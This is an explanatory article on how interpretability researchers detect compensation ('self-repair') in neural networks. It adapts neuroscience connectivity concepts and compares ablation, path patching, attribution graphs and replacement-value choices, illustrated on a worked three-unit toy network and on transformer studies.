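# Diagnosing distributed computation in neural networks with causal connectivity methods

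## Connections, interventions and compensation in a trained network

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the units (the weights), and nobody decides in advance which unit will do what. To explain how a trained network produces some behaviour, researchers therefore have to work out afterwards which parts do what. One common method, ablation, resembles the study of brain injuries in that researchers disable a component and see what the network can no longer do. A component is any part that they can intervene on separately, such as a neuron or a whole layer. They disable it by replacing its output with a value that lacks the signal under study, such as zero or an average. If the behaviour collapses, the component presumably mattered. If the behaviour survives, the component may still have mattered.

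That second conclusion is often wrong. The natural next word in the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, gets this right. They called the task indirect object identification because the missing name is the verb's indirect object. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) still uses sentences of this kind to test a method for finding backup components.

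A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score, called the logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to giving the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Three components, which they named Name Mover Heads, produce most of the final increase in the right name's logit. When they knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name in their place.

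Damaging a component without removing it can have the same outcome. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M, another small language model, in which ten heads that fetch information from earlier in the text kept running, but with their weights stored at very low numerical precision. The heads' own contribution to the answer dropped by 1.70 logits, while the model's output dropped by only 0.54.

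One possible explanation for such a gap is that a second set of components was doing the same job in parallel all along, so the first set was never necessary. Another is that components further downstream changed their output because the first set was silenced. This second possibility is called compensation, a downstream response that offsets the loss of a component's direct effect. Many papers call it self-repair. The difference matters because people often look for the cause of a behaviour in order to change it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience with those of AI interpretability, list self-repair among the reasons why finding a causal link between a component and a behaviour may not give a reliable way to fix the model.

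### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 and Pythia are transformers, as are nearly all large language models. A transformer splits its text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself, and each layer then adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it.

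An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several parallel attention heads, twelve in each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small. Each head performs two separable operations. It distributes weight over the current and earlier positions, and it copies a transformed part of what is there into the stream at the current position. In the example sentence, at the final position, a Name Mover Head puts most of its weight on "Mary" and adds a vector that raises the logit of that name. The heads' outputs are added together, so an experimenter can delete one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer.

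An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get what it adds back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove earlier layers' output in this way. A signal may therefore reach the end of the network together with later signals that oppose it, and deleting it can weaken those later signals too.

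After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary. RMSNorm, the simpler of two common normalisation methods, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. The layer normalisation in GPT-2 also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. Layers normalise their inputs in a similar way.

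Without this final division, each logit would be a plain sum of contributions, one from each head and MLP layer plus one from the original token. The sum still holds as long as the divisor stays the same, but removing a large component changes the divisor for all the remaining contributions.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists usually distinguish three kinds of connectivity, which Sporns (2007) sets out in *Brain connectivity*. Structural connectivity is the wiring, which consists of synapses and fibre pathways in a brain and of the connections that the architecture and weights make possible in an artificial network. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of components, such as a correlation, without a claim about cause. Effective connectivity is the directed causal influence of one component on another in a given state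 of the network.

The kinds of connectivity differ when written as matrices with a row and a column for every component. The structural matrix of a brain is sparse, since many pairs of regions have no direct link. The functional matrix is full, and it is symmetric because the correlation between components A and B is the same in both directions. The effective matrix is also full but not symmetric, because A may drive B without B affecting A.

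Every layer of a transformer adds to the same stream, so almost any component has a possible route to any component in a later layer at the same position in the text or further on. Elhage and colleagues compute the strength of such a route by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one, and they call the product "virtual weights". Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot influence each other. Two of the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are in the same layer. Both copy names, so their activities should rise and fall together over many sentences, and a study of functional connectivity would then link them even though neither can influence the other.

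The terms "functional connectivity" and "effective connectivity" were first used for recordings from several neurons at once (McIntosh, 2010), and brain imaging researchers adopted them later. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) traces the idea of effective connectivity to work by Gerstein and Perkel in 1969. Effective connectivity originally meant the simplest circuit diagram that would explain the observed responses. Models have remained central to the concept, partly because much of the work has to infer influence from recordings of signals over time. Granger causality, a popular test, checks whether the past of signal X improves a prediction of signal Y based on Y's own past. Friston and colleagues class this as directed functional connectivity because it detects a dependence without modelling the hidden process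 that produced it.

Usage of the term "effective connectivity" still varies. *Spectral dynamic causal modeling* treats it as the rate, in hertz, at which one region changes in response to another while everything else stays fixed. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* uses a stricter definition that requires both the wiring and a model of how each node behaves. The broad definition is enough for an artificial network, because causal effects can also be found by perturbing the system systematically and observing what changes, a method Sporns also mentions.

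The phrase "in a given state" matters in that definition because the same wiring can produce different patterns of effective connectivity. *Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits* (Battaglia, Witt and colleagues, 2012) showed this in simulations of small groups of interacting cortical areas, where the pattern depended on the dynamical state. Similarly, in a transformer with fixed weights, a head distributes its attention according to the text, so which positions influence which others depends on the prompt. An ablation also changes the state, so a map of influences that is accurate for the intact network may be wrong for the damaged one. Compensation would appear where the damaged network's map differs from the intact network's.

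### Interventions and their effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a structural causal model in order to say precisely what an ablation measures. The exogenous variables, which come from outside the model, are the tokens of the prompt. The endogenous variables are everything the network computes, including the output of each attention and MLP layer, the residual stream and the logits. A fixed function computes each endogenous variable from the variables that feed into it, called its parents, so the prompt determines all of them. Each arrow in the causal graph represents a step in the computation. The graph describes only the network's own workings and does not imply that the network has learned a causal model of the world.

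An intervention, written do(Z = z′), replaces the function that computes Z with the constant z′. This removes the arrows into Z and leaves every other function unchanged, and the experimenter then recomputes everything downstream. Ablation and patching are both interventions. In patching, z′ is the value that the activation takes on another chosen input. Comparing prompts on which a head happens to be inactive with other prompts is not an intervention, because the prompts would also differ in other ways that might explain a change in the output.

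Let Y be the output of interest, say the logit of "Mary", and let z be the value that Z takes naturally on the prompt. Let M stand for all the other components, m for their values in the intact run and m′ for their values under the ablation. The definitions are then:

- Total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y(do(Z = z))
- Direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y(do(Z = z))
- Indirect effect = Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)) − Y(do(Z = z))

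An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect, because it changes the component and lets everything downstream respond. To measure the direct effect, one changes the component but holds all the others at their intact values, so that only the path straight to the output remains. To measure the indirect effect, one keeps the component at its natural value and gives the others the values they have under the ablation. An effect is negative when the intervention lowers the output.

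The direct effect of a head or layer is easy to calculate in a transformer. If the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed, the logits are linear in the outputs of the layers, so multiplying the change in a component's output by the unembedding matrix gives the direct change in the logits. Under the same condition, the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. For the ten heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was −1.70 and the total effect was −0.54. The difference of +1.16 includes both the response of the other components and the change in normalisation.

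Only a component at the final position can have a direct effect on the next token. Components at other positions need an attention head to carry their signal there. Wang and colleagues found heads that act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Later heads use this signal to steer the Name Movers away from the name. The heads at the second "John" have no direct effect on the answer, so a method that measured only direct effects would miss them.

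An ablation can have a smaller total effect than direct effect, even though the damage might be expected to spread to whatever depends on the missing signal. McGrath and colleagues measured both effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, in part because later layers made up some of the loss (the "Hydra effect" of their title).

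They also point out that the experimenter is in an unusual position. In most causal research, the graph is uncertain and interventions are hard to carry out. In a trained network, the experimenter knows every parameter of the graph, can intervene as often as they like, and can inspect every variable. The difficulty is that there are a great many variables, most of them have no obvious meaning, and it is unclear whether neurons, heads, layers or something else are the right units to reason about.

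### A network of three units

A network small enough to calculate by hand makes the problem easier to see. It has one input x, three units, and an output y:

- A = 2x
- B = 0.75 max(0, 2x − A)
- C = −0.25(A + B)
- y = A + B + C

The expression max(0, ·) leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, much as the nonlinear function in an MLP layer does. A carries the main signal. B responds to any shortfall of A below 2x. C opposes whatever A and B produce together. For x = 1, the values in the intact network and after an ablation of A are:

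| | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A set to zero | 0 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 1.125 |

When A is removed, B becomes active and C opposes the output less. Both changes support the output, but they are different kinds of change, and we cannot tell from the output alone how much each contributes. Observing the intact network would not have identified B either, because B is zero for every x while A works normally. In that state B correlates with nothing, so it has no functional connectivity, even though the formula contains a structural connection from A to B. We have to intervene on A to see what that connection can do.

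### Three time scales

Setting A to zero in the three-unit network changed none of its formulas. The rule that switches B on was already there, and the ablation met its condition. Similarly, when GPT-2 small runs without its Name Mover Heads, its weights stay fixed and the whole response takes place within a single pass through the network. "Repair" may therefore be a misleading word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent repair is a gain already present before any ablation. On their account, a downstream unit's response varies linearly with the strength of the signal, and an ablation moves the unit to another point on the same line. They found this linear relationship for 68 of 81 downstream directions in four language models, but they tested only one kind of factual task, so it remains open how much other compensation works the same way.

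Models can also recover more slowly, as they generate tokens. Language models write one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic by altering their activations during generation. Sometimes a model broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tested, made these explicit corrections at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models made them less often. The weights are fixed here too, but by the time the model recovers, its input includes its own mistake, so a comparison with the intact run no longer holds the input constant.

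Further training is slower still, and it changes the weights. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026), for example, reports that damaged models regained accuracy over several hundred training steps. Changing the weights changes the functions in the causal model, so the result is a new structural causal model with new structural connectivity.

Comparable changes in brains overlap in time. Sporns describes anatomical connections as fairly stable over seconds to minutes but able to change considerably over hours to days, while functional connectivity can fluctuate within tens of milliseconds. A neurologist who examines a patient weeks after a stroke therefore sees the immediate response and the later rewiring mixed together. In an artificial network, an experimenter can freeze the weights and examine a single pass, so any compensation that appears there cannot result from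 relearning after the damage.

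## Mapping which components influence which

Compensation happens downstream of the damaged component, so researchers looking for it start by identifying the components it could affect. They can calculate from the weights which components can pass signals to each other, record the network's activity and look for statistical dependence, or change one component and measure how the others respond. These methods can give different results for the same pair of components, as they do for A and B in the three-unit network.

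### Reading connections from the weights

A later component picks up more or less of an earlier component's output from the residual stream depending on how the directions it reads align with the directions the earlier one writes. If one neuron writes at right angles to the direction another neuron reads, it has no direct effect on that neuron.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used this fact to survey whole models. (This is not the Wang who led *Interpretability in the Wild*.) For a component that writes through a matrix W and a later component that reads through a matrix R, the coupling coefficient is

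C = ||RW|| / (||R|| ||W||)

where ||·|| is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1. For two neurons, R and W are single vectors and C is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. For two attention heads, C equals a score that Elhage and colleagues had used on individual pairs. A head can receive a signal through its queries or keys, which together determine where it attends, or through its values, the content it copies. Each pair of heads therefore has three coefficients.

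To tell whether a value of C is high, one needs to know what unrelated components would score. Let p_k be the share of the reader's squared weight that falls on its k-th input direction, q_l the share of the writer's that falls on its l-th output direction, and θ_kl the angle between the two directions. Then

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

which is a weighted average of squared cosines. In a stream with d dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and the d axes add up to 1. No axis has an advantage over the others, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and so does any weighted average of them. Hence E[C²] = 1/d, whatever the shapes of the two components. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, which puts the chance level of C at about 0.036.

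C compares directions and ignores strength, so multiplying all of a component's weights by ten does not change C. A component that read every direction equally would score exactly at chance with every writer, even though it received everything they wrote. A high C therefore indicates a preferential link, but one component can still influence another when C is low.

Wang calculated the coefficient for every pair of components that the order of computation allows in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The pairs fall into 18 classes, which cover attention heads, MLP neurons and the matrices at the model's input and output. For GPT-2 small, which has 633 million pairs, the calculation took 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. For the largest model, which has 134 billion pairs, it took 11 minutes. The calculation needs no text, so it includes components that would be inactive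 on any prompt a researcher thought to try. This makes the weights a good place to start looking when the backup could be anywhere in the model.

Almost every component in a trained model is related to some other component. In GPT-2 small, 55% of the links into heads' keys score more than two standard deviations above chance and 34% score more than two below, compared with 2% on each side before training. Because so many links beat chance, Wang kept only those that stood out from other links of the same class spanning the same number of layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links between heads, and a clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities.

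One community of 30 heads contained the five heads that most clearly perform induction, which means copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It also contained two of the three Name Mover Heads. To test the community's role in induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better the model predicted the repeat than the original. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random sets with as many heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9%.

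The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%. Of the other 25, one head that carries information about the preceding token accounted for 1.9% by itself, and the remaining 24 accounted for 13.5%. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%. A researcher who tested small groups separately would have dismissed most of this community, because its members can compensate when others are removed.

The result held in GPT-2-medium (93.4%, against 2.0% for random sets), but the larger communities are harder to interpret. In GPT-2-large the community had 184 heads, and random sets of that size destroyed 20% to 24%. In Pythia-2.8B it had 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Random sets matched by layer inevitably overlapped with it and destroyed 90.5%, while sets drawn only from the other heads, without matching the layers, destroyed 2.9%. A community that contains almost half of the heads does little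 to narrow the search for a backup. Wang ablated only the community with the induction heads. Ablating another community from the same map would have been a more demanding control than ablating a random set.

These ablations removed heads, so they don't test whether signals pass along the links between them. Wang tested this more directly by ranking GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they couple into the five induction heads, then silencing the top 1,000 (2.7%). This reduced the copying advantage by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Silencing only the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%, so the links seem to be real but individually weak.

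Wang also pooled the couplings of all heads to identify two directions of the residual stream whose deletion destroyed 82% to 96% of the advantage in six models. In the three Pythia models, however, the deletion damaged far more than the ability to copy, raising the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats. A rise of 8 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token falls about 3,000-fold.

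Wang describes the map as a record of potential connections, not of traffic. The map also scores only direct links, although a signal can pass through several components before reaching its destination. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (Sharma, Goodman and Akarca, 2026) examines such longer routes in small recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into one another at every time step. In one task, the networks had to average noisy inputs within four groups. The direct weights between hidden units had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ideal map from inputs to outputs. Multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output, then adding up the products with a discount for longer paths, gave a correlation of 0.99.

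The figure of 0.24 should not count heavily against the weights, because hidden units have no natural order and their weights need not resemble the input-output map. The 0.99 is more informative because it shows that the routing can be recovered from the weights by following complete paths. The same sum works in the three-unit network while B is active. A affects C directly with a weight of −0.25 and through B with (−0.75) × (−0.25) = +0.1875, for a total of −0.0625. But B is active only when A falls below 2x, and the sum cannot represent that condition. Weights can thus suggest which components could compensate, but predicting which ones will do so also requires knowing the state of the network.

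### Inferring influence from recorded activity

Neuroscientists can rarely read the weights of the circuit they study, so they have developed ways to estimate influence from recordings. Granger causality, in its multivariate form, fits two regressions. One predicts signal Y from its own past and the past of every other recorded signal except X. The other adds the past of X. The result is

F = ln(error variance without X / error variance with X)

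If X adds nothing, F is zero. A value of 1.9 means adding X cuts the error variance to about 15% of what it was. Including the other signals removes any influence that passes only through them, provided they were recorded. The standard method assumes linear relationships that stay constant over the period of analysis.

Transfer entropy drops the assumption of linearity. It measures how much the past of X reduces the uncertainty about the next value of Y, given the past of Y:

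TE = H(Y now | past of Y) − H(Y now | past of Y and X)

where H is conditional entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For signals with a joint normal distribution, TE is exactly half of F. For other signals it can detect dependences that a linear regression misses, but estimating entropies over many past values takes much more data. It also remains a measure of prediction, so an unrecorded common cause can produce a link just as it can in Granger causality.

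Dynamic causal modelling tries to estimate effective connectivity itself. The researcher writes down how hidden activity evolves and how it generates the measurements. In a simple version with a single experimental input u, the hidden activity z of the brain regions follows

dz/dt = (K + uL)z + Du

where K contains the influences between regions, L the changes that the input makes to those influences, and D the direct effect of the input on each region. The researcher fits several models with different links and compares them by how well they explain the data, with a penalty for complexity. The answer depends on the candidates, because a link that is absent from all of them can't appear in the result. Considering every candidate soon becomes impractical. Three regions allow 64 wiring diagrams and six allow about a billion. The method therefore suits a small system about which the researcher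 already has definite hypotheses.

In *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) tested multivariate Granger causality, the least demanding of these methods, on a simulated network whose connections were known. The network decides between left and right. It has two units that compete to make the choice, two motor units, one inhibitory unit and one unit that encodes uncertainty. They ran 2,000 trials at each level of difficulty and analysed short windows of activity. Windows of 100 milliseconds worked best.

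Difficult decisions, where the evidence was almost balanced, revealed links that easy ones did not. The maps also differed between correct and wrong decisions. The link between the inhibitory unit and the uncertainty unit scored below 0.5 before correct choices and about 1.9 before errors. The authors recovered most of the true connections by combining both outcomes and by aligning the recordings once to the stimulus and once to the decision. They also found spurious links, mostly where one unit affected another through a third, and missed real links where activity was low. They had excluded inactive units from the start.

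More data would not necessarily remove such errors. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that even sophisticated methods with unlimited recordings from every neuron tend to infer links between strongly correlated but unconnected neurons. The bias arises when the model used for inference differs from the network's real dynamics, as it always does in practice. Strong recurrent connections make the bias worse because they spread correlations through the whole network.

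The three-unit network shows a simpler failure. B never varies while A is intact, so the recordings would be identical if the 0.75 in its formula were 7.5 or 0. An analyst who dropped inactive units, as Asadpour and Wong-Lin did, would discard B, the backup unit, before starting the analysis.

For a trained transformer, recordings are most useful for checking whether the network uses the links that its weights allow. Wang found that strongly coupled pairs of neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Granger causality fits less well because it relies on a time delay, and a later layer responds to an earlier one within the same pass. But one can create a delay by treating each of the model's responses as a time step.

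*Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) mapped these influences in twelve language models, including Qwen3-32B. The components were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few items from a large set. The researchers used labelled text to link twelve features to symptoms of depression or mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. The model then answered the same 30 questions at each of 50 steps. For each answer, it was given only its answers to the other 29 questions from the previous step, so any influence had to take exactly one step. The researchers increased one feature's activation while the model answered four related questions, but only during the first 25 steps.

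Other features rose too, and many stayed high after the push ended. To infer a causal graph, the authors tested whether each feature helped predict another at the next step after controlling for the remaining features. They repeated this on 1,000 resampled data sets and kept the links that appeared in at least 70% of them. Links were dense among the depression features and among the mania features, but sparse between the two groups.

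The pushes give stronger evidence than passive recording because it is known which feature was changed. They don't independently check the graph, however, because it was inferred from the same 25 steps. The activity in steps 26 to 50 was not used to infer the graph, and it supports the idea that the features sustain themselves or one another, but it doesn't test any particular link. The link strengths also come from a model fitted to the recordings, and the inference assumes that no unmeasured feature drives two of the measured ones, which is hard to believe of a network this large. The influence also travels through text that the network wrote and then read again, so the graph reveals little about connections within a single pass.

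### Intervening on components

In an artificial network, an experimenter can change one component and measure the effect on another. When the change is vanishingly small, the effect per unit of change is a derivative. The Jacobian is the table of these derivatives for the effect of each component on every other in the network's current state. Derivatives take little compute, because a single backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the sensitivity of one chosen quantity to every earlier activation. The experimenter can let the components in between respond, which gives a total derivative, or hold them fixed, which gives a direct one.

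A finite perturbation changes the component by a definite amount, and ablation is an extreme case. It requires a new forward pass for every component and every size of change, but it measures what the network really does after that change. The three-unit network with x = 1 shows why this can be worth the cost:

| Change to A | B |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Raise A from 2 to 2.1 | 0 |
| Lower A from 2 to 1.9 | 0.075 |
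| Lower A from 2 to 0 | 1.5 |

The intact state lies exactly on the kink of the function max(0, 2x − A), where the slope is −0.75 on one side and 0 on the other, so the derivative does not exist. Software usually reports 0 at such a point, and the Jacobian then contains no link from A to B. Without that link, the derivative of y with respect to A is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which predicts that removing A will lower y by 1.5, to 0, when it actually lowers y by 0.375.

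Few neurons in a large model will sit exactly on a kink. But a neuron that is switched off by a wide margin has a derivative at or near zero, and a large ablation can still switch it on. Sharma and colleagues mention a related case in their recurrent networks, where the Jacobian can be zero at time steps that contain only noise, even though a path from input to output exists. Derivatives are therefore suitable for scanning a whole network, and finite changes in both directions are suitable for checking the components that matter.

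Path patching isolates the route that an influence takes, which neither method does by itself. *Interpretability in the Wild* used it to trace the circuit in GPT-2 small. Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how much head S affects the answer through a later head T. The experimenter first runs the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, storing the activations from both. They then rerun the original prompt, replacing S's output with its output from the altered prompt and holding all other heads at their original outputs, and record the input to T. In the last run, they give T this recorded input and let the model recompute everything after T. The change in the answer is the effect of S through T. The MLP layers recompute throughout, so a "direct" route from S to T can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

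Researchers found the heads that influence the Name Movers by patching paths into the Name Movers' queries. The result depends on the path, the altered prompt that determines the replacement signal, and which components the experimenter freezes. In the three-unit network, setting A to zero while B stays at its intact value changes C from −0.5 to 0. If B can respond, C changes only to −0.375. Both values are correct, but the first excludes B's response to the change in A. An experimenter who always freezes B will never see it compensate, so one of the tests needs B as the receiver.

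Path patching is also slow to apply to every connection. GPT-2 small has 9,504 ordered pairs of heads in different layers, and each would need its own test for every pair of prompts. Path patching makes most sense after an analysis of weights or derivatives has narrowed the candidates to a short list.

Attribution graphs trace many routes at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers whose units are sparse features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. For one prompt, they then froze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values in the original model, and added error terms to correct the replacement's errors. With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes a link in the graph.

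The graph can show how information moved from "Mary" to the final position, but not why a head attended to "Mary", because the attention pattern was an input to the calculation. Features that were inactive on the prompt contribute nothing, so they do not appear, even if suppressing them was an essential step. A feature that behaved like B would be missing from the graph of the intact model. Finding it would require perturbing the model and seeing what becomes active.

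### Perturbing a fitted model instead of the system

Researchers cannot silence every neuron in a living brain one at a time and replay the same moment each time. They can instead train an artificial network, called a surrogate, to predict recordings of the brain's activity, and then perturb the surrogate. Because the intervention is on the surrogate, its result applies to the brain only if the surrogate responds as the brain would, even to changes that may not appear in the recordings.

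Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, checked this in a simulated zebrafish, where they knew every connection. A language model wrote and refined hundreds of programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the fish's visual and movement circuits. On familiar kinds of visual motion, the best program reduced prediction error almost tenfold compared with established forecasting methods. Yet its Jacobian largely lacked the inputs from an early visual area to a later one and contained feedback within the later area that did not exist in the simulation. Its predictions were also worse on a new kind of motion.

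Repeating the search with information about which connections exist, but not about their strength or whether they excite or inhibit, reduced the error in the best program's Jacobian more than 30-fold. In another test, which pushed the units to an extreme state and tracked their return to rest, the error fell more than fivefold. The conditions were favourable, with complete recordings and known sensory input. Real recordings have noise and missing neurons, which the authors leave to future work.

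In the three-unit network, a surrogate that learned y = 0.75A would predict every intact recording perfectly. But setting A to zero gives an output of 0 in the surrogate and 1.125 in the real network. Knowing that A connects to B would not be enough to correct this, because the intact recordings contain no information about the connection's strength. Estimating it requires recordings in which A falls short.

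The replacement model used to build an attribution graph is also a surrogate, but its builders have access to the original model. Ameisen and colleagues could therefore treat the links in their graphs as hypotheses and test them by perturbing the same features in the original.

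## Choosing what replaces a removed signal

An ablation takes away a component's output, but later layers still read from the residual stream, so the experimenter has to put some value in its place. The choice of value affects the result. Suppose the data for the three-unit network are x = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which give A the values 1, 2 and 3. For x = 1, five ways of replacing A lead to these values:

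| Replacement for A | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 1.125 |
| Value from x = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.4375 | 1.3125 |
| Value from x = 1.5 | 3 | 0 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Optimal constant | 1.17 | 0.625 | −0.448 | 1.344 |

The mean of A equals its value at x = 1, so mean ablation changes nothing at that input. An experimenter who tested only this input would conclude that the network does not need A. Replacing A with its value from x = 1.5 raises the output by 0.75. B, the backup unit, responds to three of the five replacements.

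Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm performance. The replacement deletes the information that the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head that normally signals "Mary" signals "Alice" instead, the model loses the original name and is also given a misleading one. The false signal may also contradict what other components carry and so produce activations that never arose in training. The harm from deletion shows how much the network needs the component, but the measured loss also includes any harm from spoofing.

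### Six kinds of replacement

Zero ablation shows how the network performs when a component adds nothing to the residual stream. The replacement value is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. But zero may be far from anything the component normally produces. If a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, training will have adjusted the later layers to that vector, and removing it disrupts their computation even if the vector carried no information about the input.

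Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, and shows how much the network depends on variation around that average. It preserves whatever part of the output is common to all the prompts. If the correct completion of every prompt is a name, the average may still make names more likely than other words, and the test will miss that contribution. The average can also be a value that no prompt produces, such as 0 for a neuron whose output is always either −1 or 1.

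Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, which shows what happens when the component responds to the wrong input. The replacement is a natural value with no information about the present input, but it contains information about another input, so spoofing is likely. The result also depends on which prompt is drawn. In the three-unit network, the three equally likely draws give an average output of 1.69 at x = 1, which is higher than the intact output because B offsets part of a shortfall in A but none of an excess.

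Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with its value on a partner prompt that differs only in the property under study, such as the same sentence with different names. This shows whether the component carries that difference. The replacement keeps the information the two prompts share, some of which may help the model answer correctly. This shared information also makes the replacement less likely to conflict with other components. However, every prompt needs a suitable partner, which is hard to design for any behaviour more general than a simple task.

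Adding noise shows how the network performs with a degraded signal. Experimenters usually add it to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of a few important tokens. Some of the original signal survives, and how much depends on the noise level. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that a model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than usual. Noise that averages zero can also shift the average output. For example, adding either +1 or −1 to A at x = 1 gives a mean output of 1.78 instead of 1.5.

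Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a) is the output with the component held at a, and L measures the difference between them. Any other replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random choice among constants, so none can have a lower average loss. Optimal ablation therefore shows how well the network could do without any information from the component, and Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation entirely to spoofing.

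"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compared the methods on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Optimal ablation gives the lowest loss by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the loss under the older methods comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

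The choice of replacement also affects whether a proposed circuit looks good. When Li and Janson used the other methods to remove everything outside a circuit, an automatic search found circuits that were smaller than the one Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand and had 84% to 85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. If the hand-made circuit does contain the important components, as Li and Janson assume, the other methods made it look much worse than it is.

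Optimal ablation is hard to interpret when studying compensation, because a small loss may mean either that the removed component does little or that the rest of the network compensates well for losing it. In the three-unit network, with squared error as the loss, the optimal constant for A is 7/6 (about 1.17), well below the mean of 2. A low value reduces the loss because B can offset a shortfall, so the search for the best constant finds the value at which the backup is most useful. The definition also allows constants outside the component's natural range.

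These results come from models released in 2019. Ahmad and colleagues found a related problem in four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared each replacement value with the neuron's activations on a true statement and on its false counterpart. The position of the zero or mean value relative to these two activations differed for every pair, and when the activations were close together, the replacement could lie far outside the interval between them. The same ablation method therefore intervenes with different strengths on different prompts.

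### Unit, position, prompt pair and output measure

The experimenter must also decide how large a part to replace. A large unit can contain both a component and its backup. Setting A and B to zero together gives y = 0, which hides B's ability to compensate for A. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) examined groups of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the prompt and restored the layers' original activations. Restoring several layers at once had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring them one by one. A joint intervention can capture such interactions, but it cannot show which layer was responsible. Intervening on individual heads or neurons locates effects more precisely, but each may carry too little of a shared signal for its effect to be noticeable.

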